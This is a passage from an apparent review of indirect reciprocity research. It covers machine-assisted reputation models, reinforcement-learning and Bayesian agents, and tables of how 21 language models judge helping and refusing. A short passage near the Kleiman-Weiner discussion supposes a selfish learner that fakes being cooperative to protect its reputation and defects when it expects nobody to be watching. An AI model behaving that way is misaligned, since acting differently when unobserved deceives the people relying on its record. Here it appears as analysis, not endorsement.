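which gives m = (1 − τ)/(2 − τ). The cooperator is good with probability 1/(2 − τ), so the difference is only τ/(2 − τ). Cooperation starts to pay when τ exceeds two thirds. The same calculation gives a threshold of one half for simple standing and about 58% for shunning.

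Once nearly everyone cooperates, the difference is 1 under all four rules, and cooperation holds whenever τ is above one third. Under stern judging, a population with τ = 0.5 could therefore stay cooperative, but a lone cooperator could not start cooperation. This helps explain why cooperation might jump suddenly as contact with the machine increases.

### Results by rule and strategy

The full model adds human discriminators, errors and chance. These can all move the thresholds, but the results follow a similar order. Pires and Santos found that without the machine there was almost no cooperation under simple standing, stern judging or shunning, even when the benefit was much larger than the cost. Cooperation was highest under image scoring, but people helped each other less than 65% of the time at the benefit values shown in the paper.

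A discriminating machine raised cooperation under every rule. Under simple standing, a little contact was enough to produce very high cooperation. Under image scoring, a little contact also increased cooperation. Under stern judging and shunning, it took more contact, but cooperation then jumped to almost universal levels. Cooperation here counts only help between people, so help from the machine does not inflate the results.

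Under simple standing with b = 3, the whole population defected without the machine. With enough contact with the machine, most people became unconditional cooperators and the rest were discriminators. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the machine. In earlier models, unconditional cooperators eventually let defectors back in. Here the machine keeps refusing to cooperate with defectors and never drifts to another strategy. Cooperation therefore depends on the machine staying, because a population of mostly unconditional cooperators has little defence of its own against defectors.

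Disagreement did not always fall when cooperation rose. It fell under simple standing and stern judging, hardly changed under image scoring, and rose under shunning. The increase under shunning was an improvement, since people had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad.

As in the public model, the machine had to discriminate by reputation to increase cooperation. A machine that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and in most cases left almost no cooperation under the other two rules. A machine that always defected also reduced cooperation in most cases. Both machines take up encounters in which people could otherwise have been rewarded for a good reputation.

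### Judging machines as people judge each other

Pires and Santos repeated the analysis with the same rule for judging people and the machine. Results under image scoring did not change, because people already judged the machine that way. Under simple standing, cooperation was higher than before, because people no longer condemned the machine for justified refusals. Under shunning, cooperation needed a larger benefit to spread, because observers condemned the machine even for helping someone they considered bad. In general, more lenient judgment of the machine led to more cooperation.

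Under stern judging, cooperation rose sharply at a lower benefit than before, but people's opinions of one another stayed as random as a coin toss. The machine still made cooperation worthwhile by helping cooperators and refusing to help defectors. It no longer helped people tell the two apart, so in this case it promoted cooperation without solving the punishment dilemma.

Pires and Santos suggest that judging machines by the act alone might do more for cooperation than judging them by more complex rules. Their results support this only in part, because two of the three rules that take account of the recipient produced more cooperation when people applied them to the machine as well. Action-based judging has a stronger case if the aim is agreement, since it was what allowed the machine to improve people's opinions under stern judging.

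### Machines that disagree

All these results assume that the machines agree perfectly, an assumption Pires and Santos never relax in the private model. If the machines kept separate opinions, one machine might consider another bad and approve of people who refused to help that machine. The direct test would then separate cooperators from defectors less reliably. Such disagreement is plausible, since judging rules obtained from language models vary widely both within and between models, according to a seminar announcement from the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperation Through Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

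Machines that share one record always agree, so if the record wrongly labels a person bad, none of them will help that person until it changes. If each machine kept its own record, some might still help.

A related model indicates that some independence can be useful. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models an institution that combines several observers' opinions and broadcasts one verdict on each person. A strict institution calls someone good only if all its observers do, while a tolerant one needs one favourable opinion. In simulations of 50 agents with b = 5 and c = 1, the best institution always had more than one observer, and two were usually enough. Strict institutions worked best under stern judging and simple standing, and tolerant ones under image scoring and shunning.

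Under image scoring, if each observer independently reverses 2% of verdicts, a single observer wrongly condemns 2% of helpful acts, but both members of a pair wrongly condemn the same helpful act only 0.04% of the time. A tolerant pair therefore rarely starts a chain of refusals by mistake, although it also calls about 4% of refusals good. A shared database that combined two judgments might have the same advantage over a single machine if their errors were independent, but two copies of one system would probably make many of the same mistakes.

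The private model also simplifies disagreement among people. Its equations track the average reputation of each strategy and treat two observers' opinions of someone as independent once that person's strategy is known. The model therefore cannot show the individual outcasts that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found under simple standing, or whether a machine would help such people recover.

### Two labels and a fixed strategy

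Both models label agents only as good or bad, so neither can represent the neutral verdict that people gave to justified defection in experiments. Pires and Santos come closest to a neutral verdict when they interpolate between rules for judging the machine, so that a given act earns it a good label with some intermediate probability. Cooperation rose as the judgment became more lenient, which suggests that a machine could be useful even if people did not always approve of its justified refusals. However, a machine judged good half the time differs from one that everyone considers neutral, because donors might have a separate policy for neutral recipients.

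The private model also assumes that human discriminators help a machine with a good label as readily as they help a person. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people may feel less obliged to reciprocate with an artificial agent, even when it cooperates. That would make the machine's best source of information less reliable. It would record people as defectors if they always helped each other but saw no reason to help a machine, and it would then refuse to help them.

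The assumption that the machine's strategy is fixed has been followed up most directly. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), Neto, Pires and colleagues replace the fixed machine with one that learns, and base its partners' behaviour on an experiment. They analysed the choices of 116 children aged 8 to 10 in a stag hunt with LEGO bricks. The child and a robot each had three bricks. If both played their bricks, each ended with five. If only one did, that player lost all three. A player who held back kept three, whatever the other did.

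Each child first watched the robot play with another child. After seeing it cooperate, 81% of children cooperated with it, compared with 36% after seeing it refuse. A researcher controlled the robot remotely, so the robot learned nothing in the experiment. An algorithm did the learning in a simulation, where it met a long series of partners who cooperated at these two rates.

For the algorithm, cooperating every time earns 5 × 0.81, or about 4.1 bricks per round, compared with 3 for always holding back. But the first attempt to cooperate after a refusal earns only 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 on average, because the next partner has just seen the refusal. An algorithm that tries cooperation only occasionally may therefore estimate that cooperating earns less than holding back. Two of the three standard algorithms that Neto and colleagues tested still cooperated in about 95% and 93% of rounds, after tuning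 for this game. The third, Thompson sampling, cooperated in only about 60%.

A machine may fail to become reliably cooperative even when its partners reward cooperation. The simulated children judged the robot only by its last act and never changed how they responded, so the model does not show what happens when people and machines adapt to each other.

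## Agents that learn to cooperate or infer each other's motives

The robot that Neto and colleagues simulated learned from partners whose responses never changed. If everyone in a population is learning, each agent's partners also keep changing their behavior, and a judging rule that is stable in theory may never become established. A good reputation brings no benefit until other agents act on it, and they have little reason to do so while nobody else does.

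Evolutionary models avoid part of this problem because their agents copy complete strategies, such as discrimination, from one another. A reinforcement learning agent has no strategy to copy and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

### What a Q-learner finds out

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a number, Q, for each act in each situation. Q is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each encounter, the agent updates one entry:

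new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward in the next encounter counts compared with the same reward now. The agent normally picks the act with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it acts at random, so it keeps trying alternatives.

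Suppose that stern judging is in force and that both agents in an encounter see both labels and decide simultaneously whether to help each other. Let b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, with every entry starting at zero. If everyone else refuses, an agent that helps a good partner gets −1, and its entry for helping falls to −0.1. It now has a good label, but nobody rewards it for that. Its entry for refusing is still 0, so it goes back to refusing. A second attempt at helping lowers the entry for helping to −0.19, and further attempts push it towards −1.

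Among discriminators, the same agent would learn the opposite. If it always helps good partners, it earns 2 per encounter, for a discounted total of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If it refuses once, it earns 3, but the next partner gives it nothing, and it must help that partner, losing 1, to recover its own good label. Its total is then 3 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.3, so helping is better by 1.7.

If a share z of the population discriminates and the rest refuse everybody, the advantage of helping a good partner is

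γbz − c = 2.7z − 1

which is positive only if z exceeds 37%. Random exploration does nothing to reach that share, because an agent acting at random helps good and bad partners equally often.

### Learners that start without a convention

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten Q-learners under the stern judging norm, with one central observer that assigned the wrong label 0.1% of the time. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. The agents gave future rewards a high weight (γ = 0.99) and acted at random 10% of the time.

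When the benefit was ten times the cost, the learners cooperated only about 40% of the time. When it was five times the cost, they cooperated hardly more than under an ineffective rule, whereas evolutionary models with ten agents predict 70 to 75% cooperation. Agents typically ended up refusing everyone, whatever their label. By the reasoning above, adjusted for random acts, three of an agent's nine partners would have to discriminate for helping to be worthwhile at the lower benefit, and two at the higher benefit.

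Stern judging also makes it harder to agree on what the labels mean. Anastassacos and colleagues call them 0 and 1 and give neither a meaning in advance. Swapping the labels leaves stern judging unchanged, so a population that helps agents labelled 0 can do as well as one that helps agents labelled 1. If learners split between the two conventions, their incentives cancel out. Image scoring avoids this ambiguity because one label always goes to those who helped. This is an advantage of judging by the act when learners start without a convention.

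The learning table may have contributed to the failure. The paper describes the table's situations as opponents' reputations, but the strategies it analyses use both agents' labels. If the table left out the learner's own label, the learner would credit any help it received to its current act instead of the earlier act that had earned its good label.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to seed the population with agents that followed a fixed strategy, so that the other agents' labels affected their rewards from the start. The other was an "introspective" reward, a bonus proportional to how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself. An agent that never cooperates would earn nothing against its copy, so the bonus favours cooperative strategies. Together, the remedies stabilised cooperation, even when the agents also had to learn how to assign reputations.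 But the bonus changes what the agents are trained to maximise, so the result does not show that reputation alone would have been enough.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) let learners give up some of their own payoff to reduce another agent's. Letting agents punish their own partners promoted cooperation, and it worked better when agents also had reputations and could choose their partners. Adding punishment by third parties produced the most cooperation, but agents earned more in total when they punished only their own partners, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both agents involved.

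Dasgupta and Musolesi also describe an earlier study in which learning agents chose partners by reputation, defined as each agent's most recent action, and came to cooperate. They point out that an agent could exploit this definition by cooperating occasionally to attract a partner, then defecting.

### Reputation without a prescribed rule

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave the agents no labels or judging rule. Three agents took turns playing a prisoner's dilemma in pairs while the one left out watched. Their neural networks could remember past rounds, and the payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2.

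During training, the agents shared some of each other's rewards, in proportions that changed at random between episodes. Each agent received only noisy information about who shared with whom, so it had to watch how others behaved to tell which of them shared its rewards. For the tests, Baker removed both the sharing and the uncertainty, so the agents played the ordinary selfish game.

In one test, an agent watched a newcomer play with the third agent and did not meet the newcomer until the last round. The agent refused a newcomer that always defected much more often than one that always cooperated. Agents trained only on their own rewards never learned to do this, and neither did agents that shared rewards but knew exactly who shared with whom.

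In a second test, an agent had time to build a relationship with a partner, then watched that partner meet a defector. When the agent later met both, it cooperated more with its old partner, by up to 60% in some training runs, but far from perfectly. Results improved when agents had sometimes trained against earlier versions of one another. Baker also reports that reputations formed much more reliably in later experiments that allowed hostile preferences.

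These agents clearly used what they had seen, but we can't tell from the tests how they judged it. As in Wedekind and Milinski's game with Swiss students, image scoring and simple standing would both have produced the first result. In the second test, the old partner may have kept its good standing because it had cooperated with the agent earlier, however it treated the defector.

### How much the future must count

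In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), Geng, Chen and colleagues derive exact conditions for a way of behaving to be stable among learners. It is stable if the prescribed act has a higher long-run value than the alternative in every situation. Small errors in the agents' estimates then correct themselves.

For image scoring, with a probability q of seeing a partner's reputation, the condition is

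γq > c/b

This adds the agent's concern for the future to the old condition q > c/b. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, γ must exceed about 0.37. An agent that cares only about the current encounter has γ = 0 and never helps, no matter how visible reputations are.

The result applies only to agents that must refuse bad recipients and can choose only how to treat good ones. If agents could also help bad recipients, they would do better by helping them whenever γq > c/b. Discrimination would then be unstable, which is the usual weakness of image scoring.

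Geng and colleagues simulated 100 of these restricted agents with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The learning rate was 0.1, and exploration fell from 100% to 1%. On average over 100 runs, the agents moved from refusing everyone to discriminating.

The restriction probably helped here too. An agent exploring at random helps half of the good partners it meets but none of those it knows to be bad. If everyone acts this way, a good label is worth 0.999 × 5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 2.25, in the next encounter, which is more than the cost of helping. So reputation has value before any agent has learned anything, which was not true for the learners under stern judging in 2021.

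Geng and colleagues study the leading eight with agents who are free to help or refuse anyone. If agents can almost always see reputations and rarely explore, all eight are stable when γ > c/b. Action-based and person-based judging therefore require agents to have the same concern for the future, but only the person-based rules make discrimination stable without forcing agents to refuse.

The ten learners in the 2021 study met this condition, since they had γ = 0.99 and needed only γ = 0.2 when b was five times c, so something other than impatience stopped them. In the newer simulations, learners that began by refusing everyone could reach each of the leading-eight strategies. The two studies differ in so many settings, including the learning rate and the pattern of exploration, that we can't tell which difference mattered.

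Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from defection to chance. Each agent updates its table from a batch of encounters, 64 in the main simulations, and a small batch can make helping look profitable by luck. They tested the effect of batch size in a stag hunt, where cooperation and defection are both stable, as they are in a population with a reputation system. The rate at which learners escaped from defection fell exponentially as the batch grew, so more accurate learning can keep agents defecting for longer.

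A high cooperation rate among learners does not prove that reputation is responsible, either. Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners who start with the same optimistic estimates can keep cooperating in a donation game without reputations if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

or about 42% when b = 3 and c = 1. When refusing begins to look better, both agents switch to it and quickly learn that mutual refusal earns nothing. They hardly update their high estimate of helping in the meantime, so they return to it. Refusing is still the better act for each agent, and with more exploration they discover this. Simulations of learners therefore need a comparison in which the labels carry no information, like the ineffective rule used in 2021.

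In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation changes how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn, instead of directly rewarding help.

### Joining a community that already has ratings

A single learner that enters a community where others already care about reputation has to work out what earns a good one. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, using a donation game where a donor can give any amount between 0 and 1 and the recipient then rates the donor on the same scale. Nobody tells the learner whether a rating of 1 is praise or blame, and it has to learn how to rate others as well as how much to give.

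Rewards are hard to trace to their causes because a gift affects the recipient's rating of the donor, which affects what later donors give, and their gifts change their own reputations in turn. The learner therefore fits a model of how each of the others gives and rates, using only public observations. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in its own behaviour would affect the others' predicted gifts and ratings, and through them its own payoff.

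For example, suppose that giving 0.1 more raises the learner's rating by 0.08, which leads the next donor to give 0.05 more. With b = 3 and c = 1, the learner loses 0.1 and gains 0.15, so it should give more. If the recipient is a stern judge with a bad reputation, the same increase would lower the learner's rating, so it should give less. The method adds up these effects over all paths through the population.

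Lin and colleagues tested the method in three settings where the best behaviour depended on reputations:

| What the learner controlled | The other agents | What it had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its gifts | Two stern judges | Whom to give to |
| Its ratings | A defector and a "proud" cooperator that gives less when its own reputation is low | Whom to praise |
| Both | A defector and a cooperator that gives more when both its own and its partner's reputations are high | Whom to give to and whom to praise |

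In the last setting, the learner earned 99% of a full-cooperation benchmark, the same as when it had direct access to the others' decision rules. Standard learning methods ended up giving almost nothing, whatever the recipient's reputation. This was true even of LR2, which received a bonus for having a good reputation.

When each pair met only once in each role, the learner earned 79% of the benchmark. It still gave selectively but rated everyone the same. The 79% figure is the better measure of indirect reciprocity because the 99% result includes repeated meetings with the same partners. Neither figure comes from a community of stern judges or simple-standing judges. Against stern judges alone, the score stayed between 93% and 95% as the population grew from 5 to 30.

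An agent can also work out a community's rule without sharing its purpose. The learner praised the cooperator because a cooperator with a higher reputation gives more. In a version with only two acts, where it played against stern judges, it sometimes defected against partners in good standing to get the higher payoff. An observer who judged its character instead of its record might have reason to trust it less.

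Lin and colleagues also point out that learners often don't need to treat good and bad partners differently. In many established populations, the best response is one constant policy, such as always helping, and all the methods they compared learned it. The simpler learners therefore failed mainly where they had to discriminate between partners to succeed.

### Inferring what an agent values

An observer can instead ask what kind of agent would have acted as this one did. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, build an agent that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It considers three types of agent. A Selfish agent values only its own payoff, an Altruistic agent values everyone's equally, and a Reciprocator values another agent's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is a Reciprocator too:

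value of an act = own payoff + sum of (belief that the other is a Reciprocator × the other's payoff)

In a donation game, a Reciprocator therefore helps if its belief exceeds c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. It starts with a belief of one half about everyone, so it helps strangers.

After seeing an act, the observer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its earlier belief in each type by the probability that this type would act that way, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If acts go wrong at rate ε, a type performs its preferred act with probability 1 − ε. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assign every other act a probability of ε divided by the number of available acts.

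Suppose that observers know nothing about Alice, so they start at 50% Reciprocator, 25% Altruistic and 25% Selfish. With ε = 2.5%, her first act as a donor leads to these beliefs:

| What Alice does | Reciprocator | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a stranger | 66% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Refuses a stranger | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| Helps a known Selfish agent | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses a known Selfish agent | 66% | 0.4% | 33% |

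If being a likely Reciprocator counts as good, these verdicts are the same as those of stern judging. The agent follows that rule without anyone having programmed it in, because it judges actors by what they seem to value, and a Reciprocator refuses to help agents it has recognised as Altruistic. Someone who helps a known cheat therefore loses help because they look too generous.

Mistakes do less damage, however, because beliefs come in degrees. Suppose Alice has a long record and observers are 99% sure she is a Reciprocator, with the rest divided equally between the other types. If she then refuses a good partner, their belief falls to about 71%, still well above one third, and they go on helping her. Under stern judging, a single refusal would have made her bad. The same refusal does more harm to a newcomer, reducing observers' belief from 50% to 2%.

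An observer can't interpret a refusal to help without knowing what the donor believed about the recipient. That belief may depend on what the donor thinks others believe, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each agent track what every group of observers has seen in common. One shared set of beliefs is enough if everyone sees every act. If different acts have different audiences, the number of groups can reach 2ᴺ for N agents, or 1,024 for ten, whereas a conventional judging rule fits in a table of eight entries.

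### Errors in acting and in seeing

The tournaments used randomly generated games in which the number of options, the costs and the benefits kept changing. Ten agents copied successful types, as in the earlier evolutionary models. The parameters C = 1 and B = 5 set the average costs and benefits, and acts normally went wrong 2.5% of the time.

To test indirect reciprocity, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues prevented any pair of agents from meeting twice and varied how often acts were visible to all agents. Selfish agents prevailed when acts were rarely public, but when enough acts were public, Reciprocators became the most common type and average payoffs rose. Reciprocators remained successful when more than 20% of acts went wrong, although higher error rates required more acts to be public.

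Misperception did more damage. Even when everyone watched every act, Selfish agents prevailed once observers misperceived at least 7.5% of acts. As with stern judging and private opinions, a misperception leaves observers with different views of the same agent. Here, they also assume that they all saw the same thing.

The one-shot tournament included only Selfish and Altruistic rivals, with no image scorers or leading-eight strategies, so it does not show that inferring motives works better than a simple judging rule. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the Reciprocator faced stronger opponents, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and several more forgiving strategies. It was the most common strategy under almost all the conditions tested. The other cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of acts went wrong, while the Reciprocator still prevailed at two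 to three times that rate. However, those games involved direct reciprocity, and a long record with one partner gives an observer more evidence than a few encounters among strangers.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that an agent cannot fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. This holds for their Selfish type, which considers only its payoff in the current game. A selfish learner that cares about the future could help good partners and refuse bad ones to protect its label, as Geng and colleagues' conditions predict. An observer choosing among the three types would probably mistake it for a Reciprocator, and would discover the error only when the learner expected nobody to be watching.

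## Tests of language models as judges

Unlike the simulated learners, a language model starts with tendencies to judge in certain ways, because its training text contains many human opinions about helping. Researchers don't give it a judging rule, so they have to work out which rule its verdicts resemble.

Researchers test a language model as a judge by telling it a recipient's reputation, describing a donor who helps or refuses to help that recipient, and asking whether the donor is good or bad. They present each of the four combinations of act and reputation many times, with different names, settings and wordings. The share of "good" answers for each combination estimates the probability that the model approves of the donor. Strict image scoring would give 100% for helping and 0% for refusing, whatever the recipient's reputation, but a model can fall anywhere in between.

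### Twenty-one models, 43,200 prompts

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from 21 models in this way. They wrote five templates and filled them with every ordered pair of 16 names from four regions and with nine settings, ranging from no context to a request for money to buy food. This gave 5 × 240 × 9 = 10,800 prompts for each combination. In one prompt, the model previously had a bad opinion of Mei, who now needs help from Wei, and Wei decides not to give it. The model must then give its opinion of Wei, answering only "good" or "bad".

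One template used by Pires and colleagues describes the recipient as a bad person (judging the actor), while another describes only the recipient's last action as bad (judging the act). They broke down their results by name and setting but not by template, so it is unclear whether this difference mattered.

Nineteen of the 21 models judged practically every donor who helped a good recipient to be good. The exceptions were Gemma 2 27B (96%) and Llama 3.1 8B (85%). The table gives the percentage of "good" verdicts for the other three combinations of action and recipient. The last column names the rule that results from rounding the two percentages for bad recipients to 0 or 100%, or two rules if one of those percentages lies between 40% and 60%.

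| Model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 | 100 | 31.1 | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 | Simple standing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 | Simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.5 | 62.0 | 69.9 | Simple standing |
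| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 | 97.0 | 73.4 | Simple standing |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.3 | 99.3 | 49.7 | Image scoring or simple standing |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 46.1 | 0.7 | Image scoring or shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9 | 100 | 83.5 | None (nearly everyone is good) |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 | 99.9 | 52.9 | Image scoring or simple standing |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 61.4 | 1.3 | Image scoring |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 | Stern judging |
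| Mistral Small | 0.4 | 98.3 | 10.7 | Image scoring |
| Mistral Large | 1.5 | 98.9 | 35.8 | Image scoring |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.0 | 100 | 3.0 | Image scoring |
| Phi-4 | 2.9 | 100 | 52.9 | Image scoring or simple standing |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.0 | 100 | 20.6 | Image scoring |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.9 | 100 | 30.2 | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.2 | 100 | 30.0 | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 | Simple standing |
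| Grok 2 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 50.6 | Image scoring or simple standing |

All the models except Llama 2 7B rate helping a good recipient as good and usually rate refusing one as bad. Their ratings differ when the recipient is bad, as do those of the four classic rules. Some models match these rules only loosely. Pires and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as a mixture of image scoring and shunning, and find no consistent rule for bad recipients in Gemini 1.5 Pro or Grok 2.

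Most models approve of helping a bad recipient, as people did in the vignette experiments. People rated justified defection as neutral, but the models had only two answers to choose from. An approval rate near 50% for justified defection could therefore mean that a model is neutral, or that it approves in some settings and condemns in others.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to answer, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the prompt left the costs and benefits vague. These replies may be the closest to a neutral verdict that the format allowed. But Pires and colleagues counted them as invalid and left them out of the averages, so the 62.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers only the cases it judged.

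Approval of justified defection tended to be higher in newer or larger versions, rising from 31% to 69% between the two GPT models, from 14% to 62% between the two Claude models, and from 30% to 68% between the two DeepSeek models. Pires and colleagues see a general move from image scoring towards simple standing. But the Llama and Gemma families don't fit the pattern, and the four Llama models follow four quite different rules. Results from one version are therefore weak evidence of how the next will judge.

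### Can a discriminator keep its good name?

GPT-4o's row is useful to work through by hand. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, everyone is a discriminator who accepts GPT-4o's verdicts, and nobody makes mistakes. Agent A meets B, who is bad, and A will be a recipient next.

If B is bad and A refuses to help, A keeps a good reputation with probability 0.685 and can expect 3 × 0.685 = 2.06. If A helps, it loses 1 but has a good reputation with probability 0.997, so it can expect 3 × 0.997 − 1 = 1.99. Refusing is better by only 0.06. If B is good, A can expect 2 from helping and only 3 × 0.197 = 0.59 from refusing. A's best policy is therefore to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, even though it loses its good reputation almost a third of the time when it refuses a bad one.

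These losses do little damage to the population. With execution and judging errors at 2%, about 95% of the discriminators have a good label, compared with 34% under strict image scoring. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku's table, which excuses only 13.5% of justified refusals, raises the share to 79%.

A larger benefit can upset the balance, because a good name is then worth more. At b = 5, refusing B brings A 3.43 and helping brings 3.99. In general, refusing a bad recipient is better only if

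b × (chance of a good label after helping − chance after refusing) < c

At b = 5 and c = 1, the two chances must differ by less than 20 percentage points. Only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 meet this condition and also make it worthwhile to help good recipients. Under the other models' tables, unconditional cooperators can spread among discriminators or, with Llama 2 7B, nobody has a reason to help.

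Unconditional cooperators can spread without ending cooperation, although their spread tends to end it under strict image scoring. With GPT-4o's table and b = 5, they stop spreading once discriminators have fallen to 64% of the population. At that point, refusing a good recipient still lowers a donor's net payoff by about 1.6, so defectors cannot invade. This calculation applies only to a population that already cooperates and does not show how it came to do so.

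### Cooperation with public and private reputations

To see what would happen over the long run, Pires and colleagues put the tables into an evolutionary model of 100 people with the usual three strategies. The language model only judges, and everyone adopts its judging rule. In the main comparison, b was five times c and both error rates were 1%.

With public reputations, donors helped in about 96% of encounters under exact stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models' verdicts on bad recipients lie between those of image scoring and simple standing, which would give cooperation rates of 50% to 75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B's table of verdicts brought cooperation close to the maximum, although Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did well without following any recognisable rule.

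A model's judgments of how donors treat good recipients can undermine cooperation. GPT-4o's table resembles simple standing but produced little cooperation, which Pires and colleagues attribute to its approval of some refusals to help good recipients. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 7B's table, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good label by only 15 percentage points. That increase is worth at most 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, less than the cost of 1, and the table produced no cooperation.

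The ranking changed when each person kept private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B fell from best to worst, with almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's table produced only moderate cooperation with public reputations, but much of it remained with private ones. The reputation equations explain why. Each cell in the first two columns below gives the percentage of good opinions, first for a discriminator among discriminators and then for a lone defector among them. The last column is for a population of defectors.

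| Model | Public reputations | Private reputations | Defectors who look good when everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 / 5 | 53 / 40 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 22 | 93 / 24 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88 / 3 | 64 / 6 | 13 |

When opinions are private, discriminators who use Llama 3.3 70B's rule can hardly tell one another from defectors. Those who use GPT-4o's rule still can, but they would have trouble becoming established in a population where nobody helps, because nearly half the defectors there look good. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, most refusals count as bad whoever the recipient is, so defectors look bad in all three situations.

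A weakness of the model is that it represents disagreement by applying GPT-4o's 68.5% to each observer as an independent probability. Pires and colleagues queried the language models at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so the variation came from the names, settings and wordings. Two observers who described an encounter to the same language model in the same words would probably get the same verdict. The results for private reputations therefore apply better to people who describe events in their own words, or consult different language models, than to people who share one standard prompt.

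### Instructions, names and settings

Pires and colleagues also tried adding one of four instructions to the prompt. They give detailed results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The "motivation" instruction told the model that its opinion could affect other people's willingness to help and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, approved of helping a bad recipient 87% of the time, up from 62%, and of refusing one 44% of the time, down from 70%. By the condition above, with b = 5, helping bad recipients would then yield a higher payoff than refusing them. An instruction to maximise cooperation can therefore remove the discriminators' advantage when reputations are public, though it moves the model towards the rule that holds up best when they are private.

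The "Signalling" question was whether the verdict clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged the opposite. It lowered all four models' approval of donors who refused to help bad recipients, from 70% to 30% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 53% to 37% for Phi-4.

The other two instructions had less predictable effects. When asked what it would have done in the donor's place, Phi-4 excused 84% of justified refusals, up from 53%, but Llama 3.1 8B became stricter and approved of only 42% of donors who had helped a good recipient, down from 85%. When asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, Llama 3.1 8B condemned nearly everybody, including 98% of donors who had helped a good recipient. No instruction changed any of Qwen 2.5 7B's four figures by more than 7 percentage points.

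The models' verdicts also depended on details that are not part of any classic judging rule. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman. The gender and apparent region of the names shifted average verdicts by up to almost 10%. This is a form of actor-sensitive judging, based on identity instead of reputation.

The setting mattered more. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the request was concrete and the prompt stated the costs and benefits than when the request was vague. A community that used one of these models to track reputations could therefore end up with one judging rule for money and another for unspecified favours.

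### How fragile the verdicts are

In a larger test of wording, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 stories of real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited the stories without changing the underlying conflict and asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, who was at fault.

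Small edits to a story, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same story again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Changing how the question was asked had the largest effect. When the researchers altered only the order of verdict and explanation, or the position of the instructions, the verdicts matched just 67.6% of the time.

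Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous stories, especially those in which the model had assigned no blame. Justified defection is probably such a case, given how much the 21 models disagreed about it. The percentages in the third column of verdicts are therefore the most likely to change with another prompt, and they also determine which rule a model appears to follow.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that the models were somewhat sensitive to the actor's record. The models blamed the narrator more if the narrator mentioned having reacted this way before. Pires and colleagues could not have detected such an effect, because their prompts never mention the donor's reputation.

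### Three players and the actor's own status

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the actor's reputation and tested newer models, querying GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025. These appear to be the most recent models with published judging rules, so how models released in 2026 would judge remains an open question.

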